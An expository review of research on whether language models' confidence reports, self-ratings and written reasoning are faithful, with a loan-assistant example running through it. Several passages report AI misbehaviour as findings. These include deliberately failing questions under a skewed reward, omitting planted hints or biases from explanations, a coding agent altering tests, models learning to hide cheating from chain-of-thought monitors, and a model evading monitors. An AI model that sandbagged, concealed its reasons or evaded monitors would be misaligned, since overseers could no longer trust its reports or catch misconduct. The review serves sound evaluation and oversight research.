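Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that it earns more reward. When the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and the model has no reason to admit doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence with each answer and subtracted the Brier penalty:

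reward = y − (q − y)²

If the model states its true chance p of being correct, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This grows with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and an honest probability.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, either on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs or on mathematics. They removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the multi-paragraph questions and both from another third, which gave the model good reason to be unsure.

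| Test | Reward | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph questions | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Paragraph questions | With Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other datasets, after training on paragraph questions | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other datasets, after training on paragraph questions | With Brier penalty | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
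| Mathematics | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Mathematics | With Brier penalty | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

Both calibration and discrimination improved with almost no loss of accuracy. On the six unfamiliar datasets, calibration error was less than half as large as after ordinary training, but the stated probabilities were still typically off by 21 points, which is too much to take them literally.

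If the Brier penalty is the only part of the reward, a model can earn a perfect score by giving wrong answers and stating 0% confidence in them. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with this reward, and its accuracy fell to almost zero on every dataset.

Doubling the Brier penalty while keeping the reward for correctness causes a subtler failure. The expected reward for an honest report becomes p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is below one half, so the model scores higher by deliberately failing questions it would probably get wrong. On one dataset, accuracy was 53% on easy questions and 10% on hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% after training on correctness alone. The model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. This reward had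 no clear effect on another dataset, so a developer could miss the problem by testing on too few kinds of question.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) extended the method to agents by scoring the confidence stated at each step against the final outcome of the task. On simulated household tasks, the calibration error of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. Hathidara then compared several attempts at the same task to test whether the agent could recognize a failing attempt or only a hard task. The trained agent could tell from its first step which tasks it would probably fail, but had much more trouble telling a successful attempt from a failed one. Users could therefore trust such an agent's warning before a task more than its reassurance halfway through.

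### What confidence leaves out, and when nobody can score it

A model's confidence in an answer is not evidence of why it gave that answer. If the loan assistant relied on postcodes, and borrowers in some postcodes did default more often, its stated probabilities could be perfectly calibrated. Using postcodes might even help it distinguish borrowers who will default from those who will repay. A bank looking for a hidden reason, or a developer who wants to reward faithful explanations, has to test for that reason separately.

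A confidence report also needs an outcome to be scored against. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, notes that calibration differs from its other examples because a model can't work out the correct answer on its own. If the assistant says it is 80% sure a lending policy is fair, there may never be an agreed answer for scoring that number.

Sometimes the tester can choose a question that will have an outcome. Most of the conjectures in Khaitan and colleagues' study are still open, so nobody could score a stated probability that one of them is true. The researchers instead asked for the probability that the model would settle each conjecture, and counted any still open after about three weeks of work as failures.

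### Numeric reports of internal states

Developers also ask models to rate their own states, for example when assessing whether an AI system might have interests that deserve protection. If a model rates its happiness at 7 out of 9, no later event will show whether the number was right.

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) used a probe, which is a measurement of a model's internal activity, in place of an outcome. To build a probe for happiness, they had a model answer neutral questions while playing a happy character and then a sad one, and recorded the difference in its internal activity. The probe's score measures how far the activity at any later moment leans towards the happy pattern. They built similar probes for interest, focus and impulsivity in eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Artificially strengthening the patterns changed the models' writing in the expected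 direction, which is evidence that the probes measure something real.

The researchers then ran 100 conversations with each model and asked for a rating from 0 to 9 after every turn. Probe scores taken before the question explained an average of only 2.0% of the variation in ratings, even in the cases with a clear positive link between the two, compared with 13.6% for scores taken just before the model answered. Asking for a rating shifted the probe's score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and so did an unrelated question about the length of the last reply. A rating taken this way is therefore weak evidence of the model's state before the question.

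The ratings also did not reliably track the state being rated. A rating was linked more strongly to its own probe than to the other three in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state, and chance alone would give about 8. But the ratings were not arbitrary, because strengthening or weakening the relevant pattern moved the rating in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations.

A probe is a much weaker standard than an answer key. If a model states 90% confidence in a wrong answer, the answer key isn't in doubt, but if a model's rating disagrees with a probe, the probe may be wrong. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that their probes may measure the emotion a text expresses rather than a separate inner state. They also tested only one wording per state and no model near the size of today's leading systems.

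Researchers can also plant a known internal state in a model, as they do with rules and weights, and ask the model about it. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) describes a test that alters a model's internal activity but leaves the visible text unchanged, so the model can't find the answer by reading the conversation. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) planted patterns associated with pain. These changed the models' behaviour, and the researchers could still detect them at the point where the answer formed. But the models reported them more often than in matched control runs in only one case, by 2.2 percentage points. After training, a model could name the planted state without error, so the information was available to it even though ordinary questions hadn't elicited it.

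## Chain of thought and free-text reasons: planting a cause and editing the reasoning

A program can compare a numerical confidence with an outcome, but reasons in ordinary prose are much harder for it to check. The loan assistant wrote, "The applicant owes half a year's income and has missed a payment. Steady work does not outweigh this, so I reject." Suppose it then approves someone with the same debt, income and missed payment who has held a job for ten years instead of six. This might contradict the explanation, or ten years might be steady enough to outweigh the debt. The assistant didn't specify which other applications its reasons cover, so someone has to decide what they imply.

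Omissions are even harder to test. This explanation doesn't mention the applicant's postcode, so most readers would assume it played no part. Evidence that the postcode mattered would make the explanation misleading without contradicting any sentence in it.

Researchers supply the missing prediction themselves. Some plant a cause in the prompt and check whether the model mentions it. Others edit the model's reasoning and check whether the answer changes.

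### Reasoning before the answer and reasons after it

A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes before it answers. This text becomes part of the model's input, so it can help determine the answer. Reasons written after the answer cannot have influenced it, although they may still be accurate.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) calls reasoning causally faithful if the answer depends on the written text, and uses "explanatory faithfulness" for explanations that reflect how the model made its decision. Only reasoning written before the answer can be causally faithful, but reasons written before or after it can have explanatory faithfulness. A tester has to choose which property to measure, because planting a cause tests whether the model discloses that cause, while editing the reasoning tests whether the answer depends on the text.

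### Planting a hint

In a planted-cue test, the tester knows one thing that influenced the answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran such a test on 12 open reasoning models, which are models trained to write a long chain of thought before they reply:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question without a hint.
2. In a separate run, the model answers the same question with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong answer.
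3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the tester concludes that the hint influenced it. All other cases drop out.
4. A judge reads the reasoning from the run with the hint and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

The score is the share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. For the loan assistant, the hint could be "A senior loan officer would approve this applicant."

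Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to Young, they biased prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority figure, and the models followed the bias without mentioning it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

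Young used the same six categories of hint on 498 questions and found higher rates of acknowledgement, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and 69.7% overall. DeepSeek-R1, which Chen and colleagues had also tested, scored 74.8% in Young's study, so the higher rates don't show that newer models are more open about their reasons. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, that the judge accepted more statements as acknowledgements, and that the company serving the model may have updated it.

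The choice of judge made a large difference within Young's study too. The table gives two scores for the same responses. For the first, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the reasoning relied on the hint. For the second, a program searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and counted any match as an acknowledgement, and three other models judged the responses without a match.

| What the hint tells the model | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Phrase search, then three judges |
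|---|---|---|
| It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 36% | 69% |
| An expert professor believes this answer | 54% | 97% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 70% | 60% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 78% | 81% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79% | 88% |

The gap for the professor hint suggests that models often mentioned the professor but presented the answer as their own conclusion. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by one method and seventh by the other. Young didn't compare either method with human labels, so we can't tell from the study which is more accurate.

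The result also depends on whether a tester reads the reasoning trace or the final reply. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final replies did. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its traces and none of its replies. Young describes this as suppression, but the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and a short reply may leave out the hint along with the rest of the reasoning. Either way, a user who sees only the reply usually would not learn about the hint.

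How often a model acknowledges one kind of hint is a poor guide to how often it acknowledges another. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A developer who tested only with leaked answer keys would overestimate how often the model acknowledges hints.

### Answers the model might have given anyway

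The model might have given the hinted answer without the hint. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, work out how much this uncertainty matters. Suppose the loan assistant approves an application in 40% of runs without the hint about the senior officer and in 80% of runs with it. At least half of the approvals with the hint then depended on it:

R = (p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁ = (0.8 − 0.4) ÷ 0.8 = 0.5

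Here p₁ is the approval rate with the hint and p₀ the rate without it. Now suppose that the judge finds the hint's influence in the reasoning for 60% of the approvals with the hint. This share is m. The tester wants to know how often the judge finds it when the hint really caused the approval, but can't tell which approvals those were. The true figure lies between two limits:

(m + R − 1) ÷ R and m ÷ R

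A result below 0 counts as 0, and one above 1 counts as 1. Here the limits are 20% and 100%, so the test shows very little. If the assistant approved only 10% of the time without the hint, R would be 0.875 and the limits would be 54% and 69%. More runs can't eliminate the gap between the limits, which would remain even if the tester knew all the rates exactly. The tester needs a hint that points to an answer the model almost never gives without it.

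OpenAI's measure of how well such tests detect a hint's influence uses the upper limit. Fu and colleagues show that relying on it can hide a decline. On one group of tasks, further training raised a small Qwen model's score by 12 points when calculated from the upper limit, but lowered it by 6 when calculated from the lower limit.

### Inserting a word and searching for it in the explanation

Word-insertion tests, which Atanasova and colleagues introduced in 2023, don't need a judge. An explanation fails if inserting a word changes the answer and the explanation doesn't contain that word.

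In an example from Siegel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B read a description of an older man sweeping the ground while someone else entered a building, and judged whether this implied that the man was outdoors. It gave a 99.8% probability that the text did not settle the matter. After a program changed "building" to "grayish building", the model gave a 93.8% probability that the man was outdoors. It explained that sweeping the ground implied this, without mentioning "grayish". Few people would have thought to test that word, but a program that inserts words at random can find such influences without anyone suspecting them first.

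A model can get a perfect score on this test by repeating the whole input in every explanation. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) therefore replaced the pass rate with a correlation between how far each word shifted the model's probabilities and whether the explanation mentioned it. Siegel and colleagues simplified this to the Phi-CCT, a correlation between whether the word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. The Phi-CCT needs only the model's text, and it accounted for 92% of the variation in the original measure.

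Suppose a program inserts 1,000 words into loan applications, one at a time, and 100 of the words change the decision. One assistant tends to mention the words that changed the decision. Another, whose counts are in brackets, repeats the entire application every time.

| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation omits the word |
|---|---|---|
| The word changed the decision | 60 (100) | 40 (0) |
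| The word did not change the decision | 90 (900) | 810 (0) |

The older test looks only at the top row, where the assistant that repeats everything scores 100% and the selective one scores 60%. The correlation uses all four cells. If a and b are the counts in the top row and c and d those in the bottom row, it is:

(ad − bc) ÷ √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

For the selective assistant, this gives 0.42. For the other, the numerator and denominator are both zero because its explanations never vary. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same four cells to reward models in training, treats this case as a correlation of zero. An assistant that never mentions an inserted word also scores zero, as would one that mentioned half of them at random.

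Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, apply the same principle to planted hints. They score a model by multiplying the share of influenced answers that a monitor detects from the reasoning by the share of uninfluenced answers that the monitor correctly identifies as uninfluenced, then taking the square root. A model that always attributed its answer to the hint would score zero, although it would get a perfect score on Young's test.

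The correlation is also biased, because it tends to give short explanations better scores. Inserted words rarely change an answer. On one of Siegel and colleagues' datasets, only 1.4% of them changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer. An explanation therefore loses more by mentioning many unimportant words than by missing an important one. Siegel and colleagues address this by requesting explanations of several lengths, from very concise to very comprehensive, and measuring how well the model separates influential words from the rest across all of them.

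A program that checks for the right words can also find them in a bad explanation. *The Probabilities Also Matter* acknowledges that the test doesn't penalise illogical explanations if they mention the right words.

Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models and found that, within each family, larger models did better. But with planted hints, Young found almost no relationship between a model's size and whether it acknowledged the hint, and Hase and Potts found that larger models were no more faithful before special training. The tasks may explain the difference. Siegel and colleagues used common-sense questions, and they point out that an accurate model's true reason for its answer to such a question is probably also a plausible one. With a planted hint, the true reason may be that the model copied a professor's answer, and a model might do better to leave that out if its training rewarded explanations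 that people find convincing.

### Editing the reasoning

Tests of causal faithfulness keep the question the same and change the chain of thought. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tried four kinds of edit to the chains of thought of Claude models. The table shows these edits applied to the loan assistant.

| Edit to the reasoning | Loan example | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Cut it short | Keep only the first sentence | If the answer stays the same, the assistant didn't need the rest. |
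| Add a mistake | Write that the applicant owes a tenth of a year's income | If the answer stays the same, the assistant may not have used the figure in its reasoning. |
| Paraphrase it | Reword both sentences | If the answer changes, something in the exact wording mattered. |
| Replace it with filler | Put dots in place of the text | If the answer stays the same, the assistant could reach it without the reasoning. |

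According to Young's summary, the answers depended on the reasoning much more on some tasks than on others. A model might need its written steps for a long calculation but not for a question it can answer at once.

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) is the largest recent test of this kind. They placed a flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of a model's reasoning, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. To count as faithful, the model had to meet two conditions. First, both with and without the edit, its reasoning and answer had to support the same conclusion, or the model had to explain why it changed course. Second, the edit had to change the conclusion of the reasoning or the answer.

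Across 7,186 problems and 12 open models, 49.7% of the outputs that Han and colleagues could evaluate failed. Qwen3-32B passed 73% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B 28%. Most failures came from inconsistency after the edit, such as continuing the flawed argument and then giving the right answer without explaining the change. Such inconsistencies were most common in programming and mathematics, where the models passed 24% and 28% of the time, compared with 70% for legal questions. Han and colleagues suggest that a model has to repair an error in a proof or a program before it can finish, and often does so without comment.

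A silent repair is a fault in an explanation, because the text no longer leads to the answer. But under their definition, taken literally, a model also fails if it openly identifies the planted mistake and returns to its original conclusion, since the edit has changed neither the reasoning's conclusion nor the answer. Some of the 49.7% may therefore be good behaviour. The method is also hard to apply to commercial models, because their developers often block direct edits to the reasoning. When Han and colleagues put the flawed argument into the conversation instead, models often treated it as something the user had written.

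None of these edits can show that the reasoning is complete. Suppose the applicant's postcode makes the assistant describe the debt as a serious problem, which leads it to reject the application. Changing the sentence about the debt would change the answer, so the reasoning would pass even though it omits the postcode. This may have happened in the loan decisions that Arcuschin and colleagues found, since the model described the same debt ratio as insurmountable for one applicant and acceptable for another.

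Zaman and Srivastava (2025) use this point to defend written reasoning in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. They argue that an omitted hint can mean the text is incomplete rather than unfaithful, since no short text can list everything that affected an answer. In their tests of three small models, at least 80% of the reasoning texts failed the hint test. When they replaced these failed texts with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one combination of model and hint. Some of the texts that omitted the hint had therefore still helped produce the answer.

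Zaman and Srivastava also sampled each question 128 times and estimated the chance that at least one of 16 explanations would mention the hint. For Google's Gemma 3 4B and a hint from a professor, the chance was close to 90%. For hints in metadata or visual markers, taking more samples hardly raised it. They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness with the professor hint is incompleteness. This reading is generous, because a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its explanations would have an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. An applicant receives only one explanation, and whether it is called incomplete or unfaithful matters little to them if it omits the factor that decided the case.

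### Causes that nobody planted

A planted cue tests only for causes a researcher thought of, and real causes are usually less obvious than a note from a professor. Arcuschin and colleagues reduced this problem by automating the search. A language model read 30 inputs from each task, without seeing any decisions, and proposed concepts that might affect the outcome. A program then created two versions of each input, one that emphasised the concept and one that removed it, and compared the tested model's decisions. It reported a concept as an unmentioned bias if the effect was statistically significant after correcting for the number of concepts tested, and the tested model cited the concept in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision flipped.

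The search covered seven models and three tasks: hiring, loans and university admissions. It found biases that earlier researchers had identified by hand, such as a preference for female candidates in five of the seven models on the hiring task. It also found some that a bank might not think to check for. Two Gemma models approved loan applications written in a formal tone 3 to 4 percentage points more often, and three models favoured applicants with better English.

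To check the method, the researchers instructed a model to apply particular biases. In half of the 80 trials, they also told it to keep the bias out of its reasoning. The search found 34 of the 40 hidden biases and correctly flagged none of the 40 that the model stated openly.

This is a large improvement on a fixed list of hints, but the search still can't find a bias that the proposing model doesn't think of. The rewritten inputs can also change more than the intended concept, and a quality check removed 42% of the proposed concepts for this reason. A model can also avoid detection by mentioning everything. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned applicants' likely ethnicity and sometimes dismissed it as irrelevant. The program counts this dismissal as a mention, so it would miss a bias that the model denied having.

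Planted hints also become less useful as models learn to ignore them. In Young's study, hints changed the answer in 29% of runs, and the rest could not be used to measure disclosure. Each model's average rate ranged from 20% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 45% for Qwen3.5-27B, so these two models' disclosure scores come from different sets of questions. Hase and Potts found that one set of cues changed GPT-OSS-120B's answers 35% of the time and another only 16%.

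*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this misled OpenAI. One of its tests uses prompts that encourage a model to answer incorrectly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The test score fell during a new model's training because the prompts had almost stopped causing sandbagging, and the monitor was checking ordinary mistakes for signs of it. The fall looked as if the model had begun to hide its reasons.

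Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the answers to each problem to decide whether the prompt had a real effect and score the monitor only on the rest, so that a lucky result can't both qualify a problem and raise its score. After about 600 training steps, fewer than 10% of the problems qualified, and the researchers stopped reporting a score. The test then gives no evidence about whether the model would disclose a cause that did influence it.

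### Reading the reasoning to catch misbehaviour

Incomplete reasoning can still help someone looking for misconduct. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call the chance to read a model's reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. They value it as a way to notice undesired behaviour but warn developers not to rely on it alone.

Monitorability is a lower standard than faithfulness. It is how well a monitor, usually another model, can detect a particular behaviour from the reasoning. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that multiplies large numbers and doesn't write down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its reasoning is incomplete, but any monitor that can also work out 2 × 2 can follow it. Similarly, if a coding agent writes that it will change the tests so that its broken program passes, the monitor can detect this without a record of everything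 else that affected the decision.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, proposes three types of test. Intervention tests plant a cause and check whether a monitor can detect its effect. Process tests use problems with known solution paths and check whether a monitor can find one of them in the reasoning. Outcome-property tests start from behaviour that a program can identify in the model's actions, such as cheating on a programming task that can't be completed honestly, and check whether a monitor can recognise it from the reasoning. Outcome-property tests come closest to what a developer needs, because they measure whether a monitor detects the misconduct itself.

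Other evidence supports monitoring a model's written reasoning, with conditions. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that this can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Emmons and colleagues, cited by Fu and colleagues, found that models have more trouble evading a monitor when they need the written reasoning to complete the task. A monitor is therefore likely to be more reliable for a long plan than for a loan decision the assistant could make without writing anything. Fu and colleagues also cite evidence from Baker and colleagues that training a model against a monitor can teach it to conceal its cheating.

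Reasoning may also become less revealing in newer models. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests that instructed it to do so. The card also says that audits need methods beyond reading the chain of thought. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes the card's finding that Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information than that of earlier models in OpenAI's standard tests. If Astra writes down a plan to cheat, a developer can still act on it, but the absence of such a plan is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it was for earlier models.

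## Whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model

A free-text explanation doesn't specify which answers would contradict it, but a reader can try to infer them. Suppose the loan assistant says it rejected an applicant because of the debt and the missed payment. A reader of that explanation then sees the same application with the debt paid off and predicts the assistant's new decision. The assistant's answer in a fresh session shows whether the prediction was right. Simulatability is how well a reader can use a model's explanation to predict its answers to related inputs. If the reader is a second language model, the test can run without people.

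In early versions of the test, readers often had to predict the model's answer to the same input the explanation was about. This is too easy if the explanation gives away the answer, for example by ending with "so I reject". *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) describes a correction that uses an automated reader. The method sorts explanations by whether this reader can recover the answer from the explanation alone, measures how much the explanations help in each group, and averages the results. Later researchers mostly avoid the problem by having readers predict the model's answers to different inputs.

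### Penguins and pork belly

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) applied the test to free-text explanations from language models. In the paper's example, a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" The explanation misleads the reader if the model answers "no", but passes if the model answers "yes", even though some birds can't fly, because the test checks whether the explanation predicts the model's behaviour.

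A sensible explanation can also fail to help an observer predict the model. GPT-4 said it was hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca, explaining that people in a Muslim-majority country don't commonly eat pork. When asked whether it was hard to find pork belly there, it answered "no".

Chen and colleagues had language models write ten related questions for each explanation of a general-knowledge answer. Human readers decided whether the explanation implied an answer to each question and, if so, which one. The researchers then calculated two scores:

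- Precision is the share of implied answers that the model actually gave.
- Generality is one minus the average similarity between the questions that the explanation covers.

Scoring explanations on precision alone would reward empty claims. For example, "I would reject this exact application again" could be perfectly precise but would have almost no generality.

GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% when it reasoned before answering and 84% when it explained afterwards. People who explained their own answers scored 91.5%, compared with 82.8% for GPT-4 on the same questions. To check that the test could detect bad explanations, the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%.

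Explanations that people rated highly were not more predictive. Chen and colleagues asked people to rate explanations for factual correctness and coherence, and compared four explanations of each answer. The correlation between these ratings and precision was 0.01. The ratings were noisy, but different raters' scores correlated at 0.39, so noise probably doesn't explain the whole result. The explanations came only from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the result is still a reason to doubt that training a model on human approval will make its explanations more predictive.

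### The gain over having no explanation

A precision of 80% may owe little to the explanation, since a reader who always predicts "no change" can also score well. Mayne and colleagues therefore had each reader in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* predict with and without the explanation. Their measure is the normalized simulatability gain:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

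If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.78, the gain is 0.08 ÷ 0.30 = 0.27, so the explanation removed about 27% of the reader's errors. The same rise from 0.90 would be a gain of 0.80. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no benefit, and a negative number means readers did worse with the explanation.

The researchers took 1,000 pairs of inputs from each of seven datasets. Six contained records about people, and the questions were whether a person had heart disease, had diabetes, would have a recurrence of breast cancer, would leave a job, earned more than $50,000 or had opened a savings product. The seventh contained dilemmas about self-driving cars. Each of the 18 tested models answered one input in a pair and explained its answer. Up to five other models, the predictors, saw that input and the answer, and guessed how the model would answer the other input, both with and without the explanation.

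Every model's explanations helped on average, with gains ranging from 11% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 37% for Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. The table shows five of the 18 models, with the share of explanations after which all five predictors guessed wrong.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain | All predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11% | 15.1% |
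| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 35% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 35% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28% | 7.8% |

Very small models did worst, but among the commercial models the larger ones had no clear advantage. More reasoning before the answer helped little. For the Qwen models, the explanations written for users were more useful to predictors than the full reasoning traces, which were more than five times as long. Mayne and colleagues suggest that the length may have hidden the relevant points. The prompt also asked the models to give the important factors in the explanation, but not in the reasoning.

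These gains are solid, but even with the explanations, predictors guessed wrong in roughly a fifth of cases for most models. Some of these errors were unavoidable because the models' answers vary from run to run. Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly to find the highest gain any predictor could have achieved. It was 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, while the measured gains were 36% and 35%. Randomness therefore explains less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

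### Explanations that misled every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all the predictors guess wrong after reading it. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations met this definition. The label is a little too strong, because the definition doesn't require that any predictor would have guessed right without the explanation. Some of these explanations may have failed to correct a mistake that the predictors would have made anyway.

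One case is hard to excuse in this way. GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a self-driving car with failed brakes should continue into a barrier, killing its four male occupants, or swerve and kill four women who were crossing on a red signal. It chose to continue, explaining that keeping to the current path is generally preferable to swerving and that a car should not deliberately hit pedestrians when there is an alternative. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, although both principles required it to continue. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices and also appealed to a principle of inaction, and neither model mentioned gender.

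The researchers collected only one answer to each version, so a tester would need repeated runs to show that gender caused the change. Still, the stated principles poorly predicted what the models did next. Across all the dilemmas, the average gain from the explanations was 6%, compared with 43% on the diabetes records, and the explanations of all four Gemma models made predictions worse.

Most of the highly misleading explanations did not seem to conceal a bias. On the income records, such explanations were about equally common whether or not the related record changed the person's sex, race or age. On the cancer records, they were 1.8 times as common when the related record changed whether the patient had received radiotherapy. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mainly had trouble describing how they used relevant facts.

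The related records could differ in two features, so a failure doesn't always show what went wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000, and called her managerial job the dominant factor. It made the opposite prediction for a divorced black woman with the same job. Its explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status, and this comparison can't show which of them mattered, so a tester would have to change them one at a time.

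Explanations that help on average may also not help when a model has something to leave out. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) measured the gain on questions where a planted hint had changed the model's answer. The gain was −0.19 for Gemma 4 12B, so its explanations made predictions worse. For Qwen3.5-9B it was −0.08, which is too close to zero to distinguish from no effect.

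Luo and colleagues then tried changing the answer to fit the explanation. A second model deleted every part of the question that the explanation had not credited, and the original model answered the shortened question in a new session. For the loan assistant, this would mean removing the postcode if the explanation didn't mention it. The gains rose to 0.13 and 0.21, but with about 100 questions per model, neither is clearly distinguishable from zero.

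### People as readers, and how testers make the related questions

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested people as well as models. They started from yes-or-no general-knowledge questions and made seven sets of related questions. Three language models wrote one set each, and the other four sets came from more controlled edits: replacing a key term, changing a quantity word such as "all" to "some", adding background facts, or reversing an assumption in the question.

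When 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers, explanations raised their confidence much more than their accuracy. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Treating the 700 predictions in each condition as independent gives a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points for the difference in accuracy, so the improvement could be due to chance. Hong and Roth describe it as a modest benefit. For a bank, the extra confidence would be more worrying, because applicants might act on it.

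The benefit also depended on the related questions. Accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 points on the three sets written by language models and rose by 2 to 6 points on the edited sets, though these differences are uncertain because each set had only 100 questions. Results also varied between the automated readers. When background facts were added, the stronger of two model readers had little to gain from an explanation because it could already predict 63% of the answers without one, compared with 41% for the weaker reader. Averaged over all the sets, explanations improved the weaker reader's accuracy by about 30 points and the stronger reader's by about 15.

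The volunteers' comments help explain why some predictions got worse. One volunteer read an explanation comparing mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth use this to illustrate how a persuasive detail that doesn't determine the model's next answer can lead a reader to abandon a correct first guess.

Results from automated readers may not carry over to people. In Hong and Roth's study, the model reader's predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues had found that on general-knowledge questions, GPT-4 agreed with human readers almost as well as those readers agreed with each other. But Chen and colleagues let readers decide that an explanation implied no answer, while Hong and Roth's volunteers always had to guess. A developer who wants to know whether explanations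 help customers should therefore include some customers in the test.

### What the test costs and where it can go wrong

Testing one explanation on one related input with five predictors takes two answers from the explained model and ten predictions, five with the explanation and five without. If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.78 and the two sets of predictions are independent, the standard error of the rise is about 6 percentage points with 100 pairs and 2 with 1,000. In Mayne and colleagues' main experiment, the predictors made roughly 400,000 predictions with explanations and as many without.

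The size of the gain depends on the predictor. With explanations, Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 65.0% to 76.9%, which is 34% of the possible improvement. Gemini 3 Flash, which judged a smaller sample, rose from 79.4% to 84.2%, a gain of 23%. The five predictors ranked the explained models in a similar order, so the test is better suited to comparing models than to scoring them in absolute terms. The measure also becomes unstable when the starting accuracy is very high, because at 95%, one more correct guess in 100 adds 20 percentage points to the gain.

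Some of the benefit may come from correcting the predictors' tendency to predict too many changes. When the model's answer had stayed the same, Qwen3-32B predicted a change 39% of the time without the explanation and 20% of the time with it. Almost any argument for the original answer might have a similar effect, and explanations from other models did provide most of the benefit, although a model's own explanations were slightly more useful.

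A predictor may also rely on its own knowledge of the subject instead of the explanation, particularly when the related input is too far from the original. Suppose a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. To predict whether the model thinks a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the predictor has to know how much the model thinks a dollar bill weighs, which the explanation doesn't include. Mayne and colleagues kept the records in each pair similar for this reason. Hase and Potts, who use simulatability to train models, kept only related questions on which the predictor and the model disagreed about the correct answer. The predictor then has to use the explanation, but the questions no longer represent ordinary use.

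The test can miss an honest explanation. In one traffic dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had chosen an option arbitrarily, only because the prompt required a choice. If that was true, its next choice could go either way, so a single answer can neither confirm nor refute the explanation. The tester would have to run both versions several times and check whether the choices varied.

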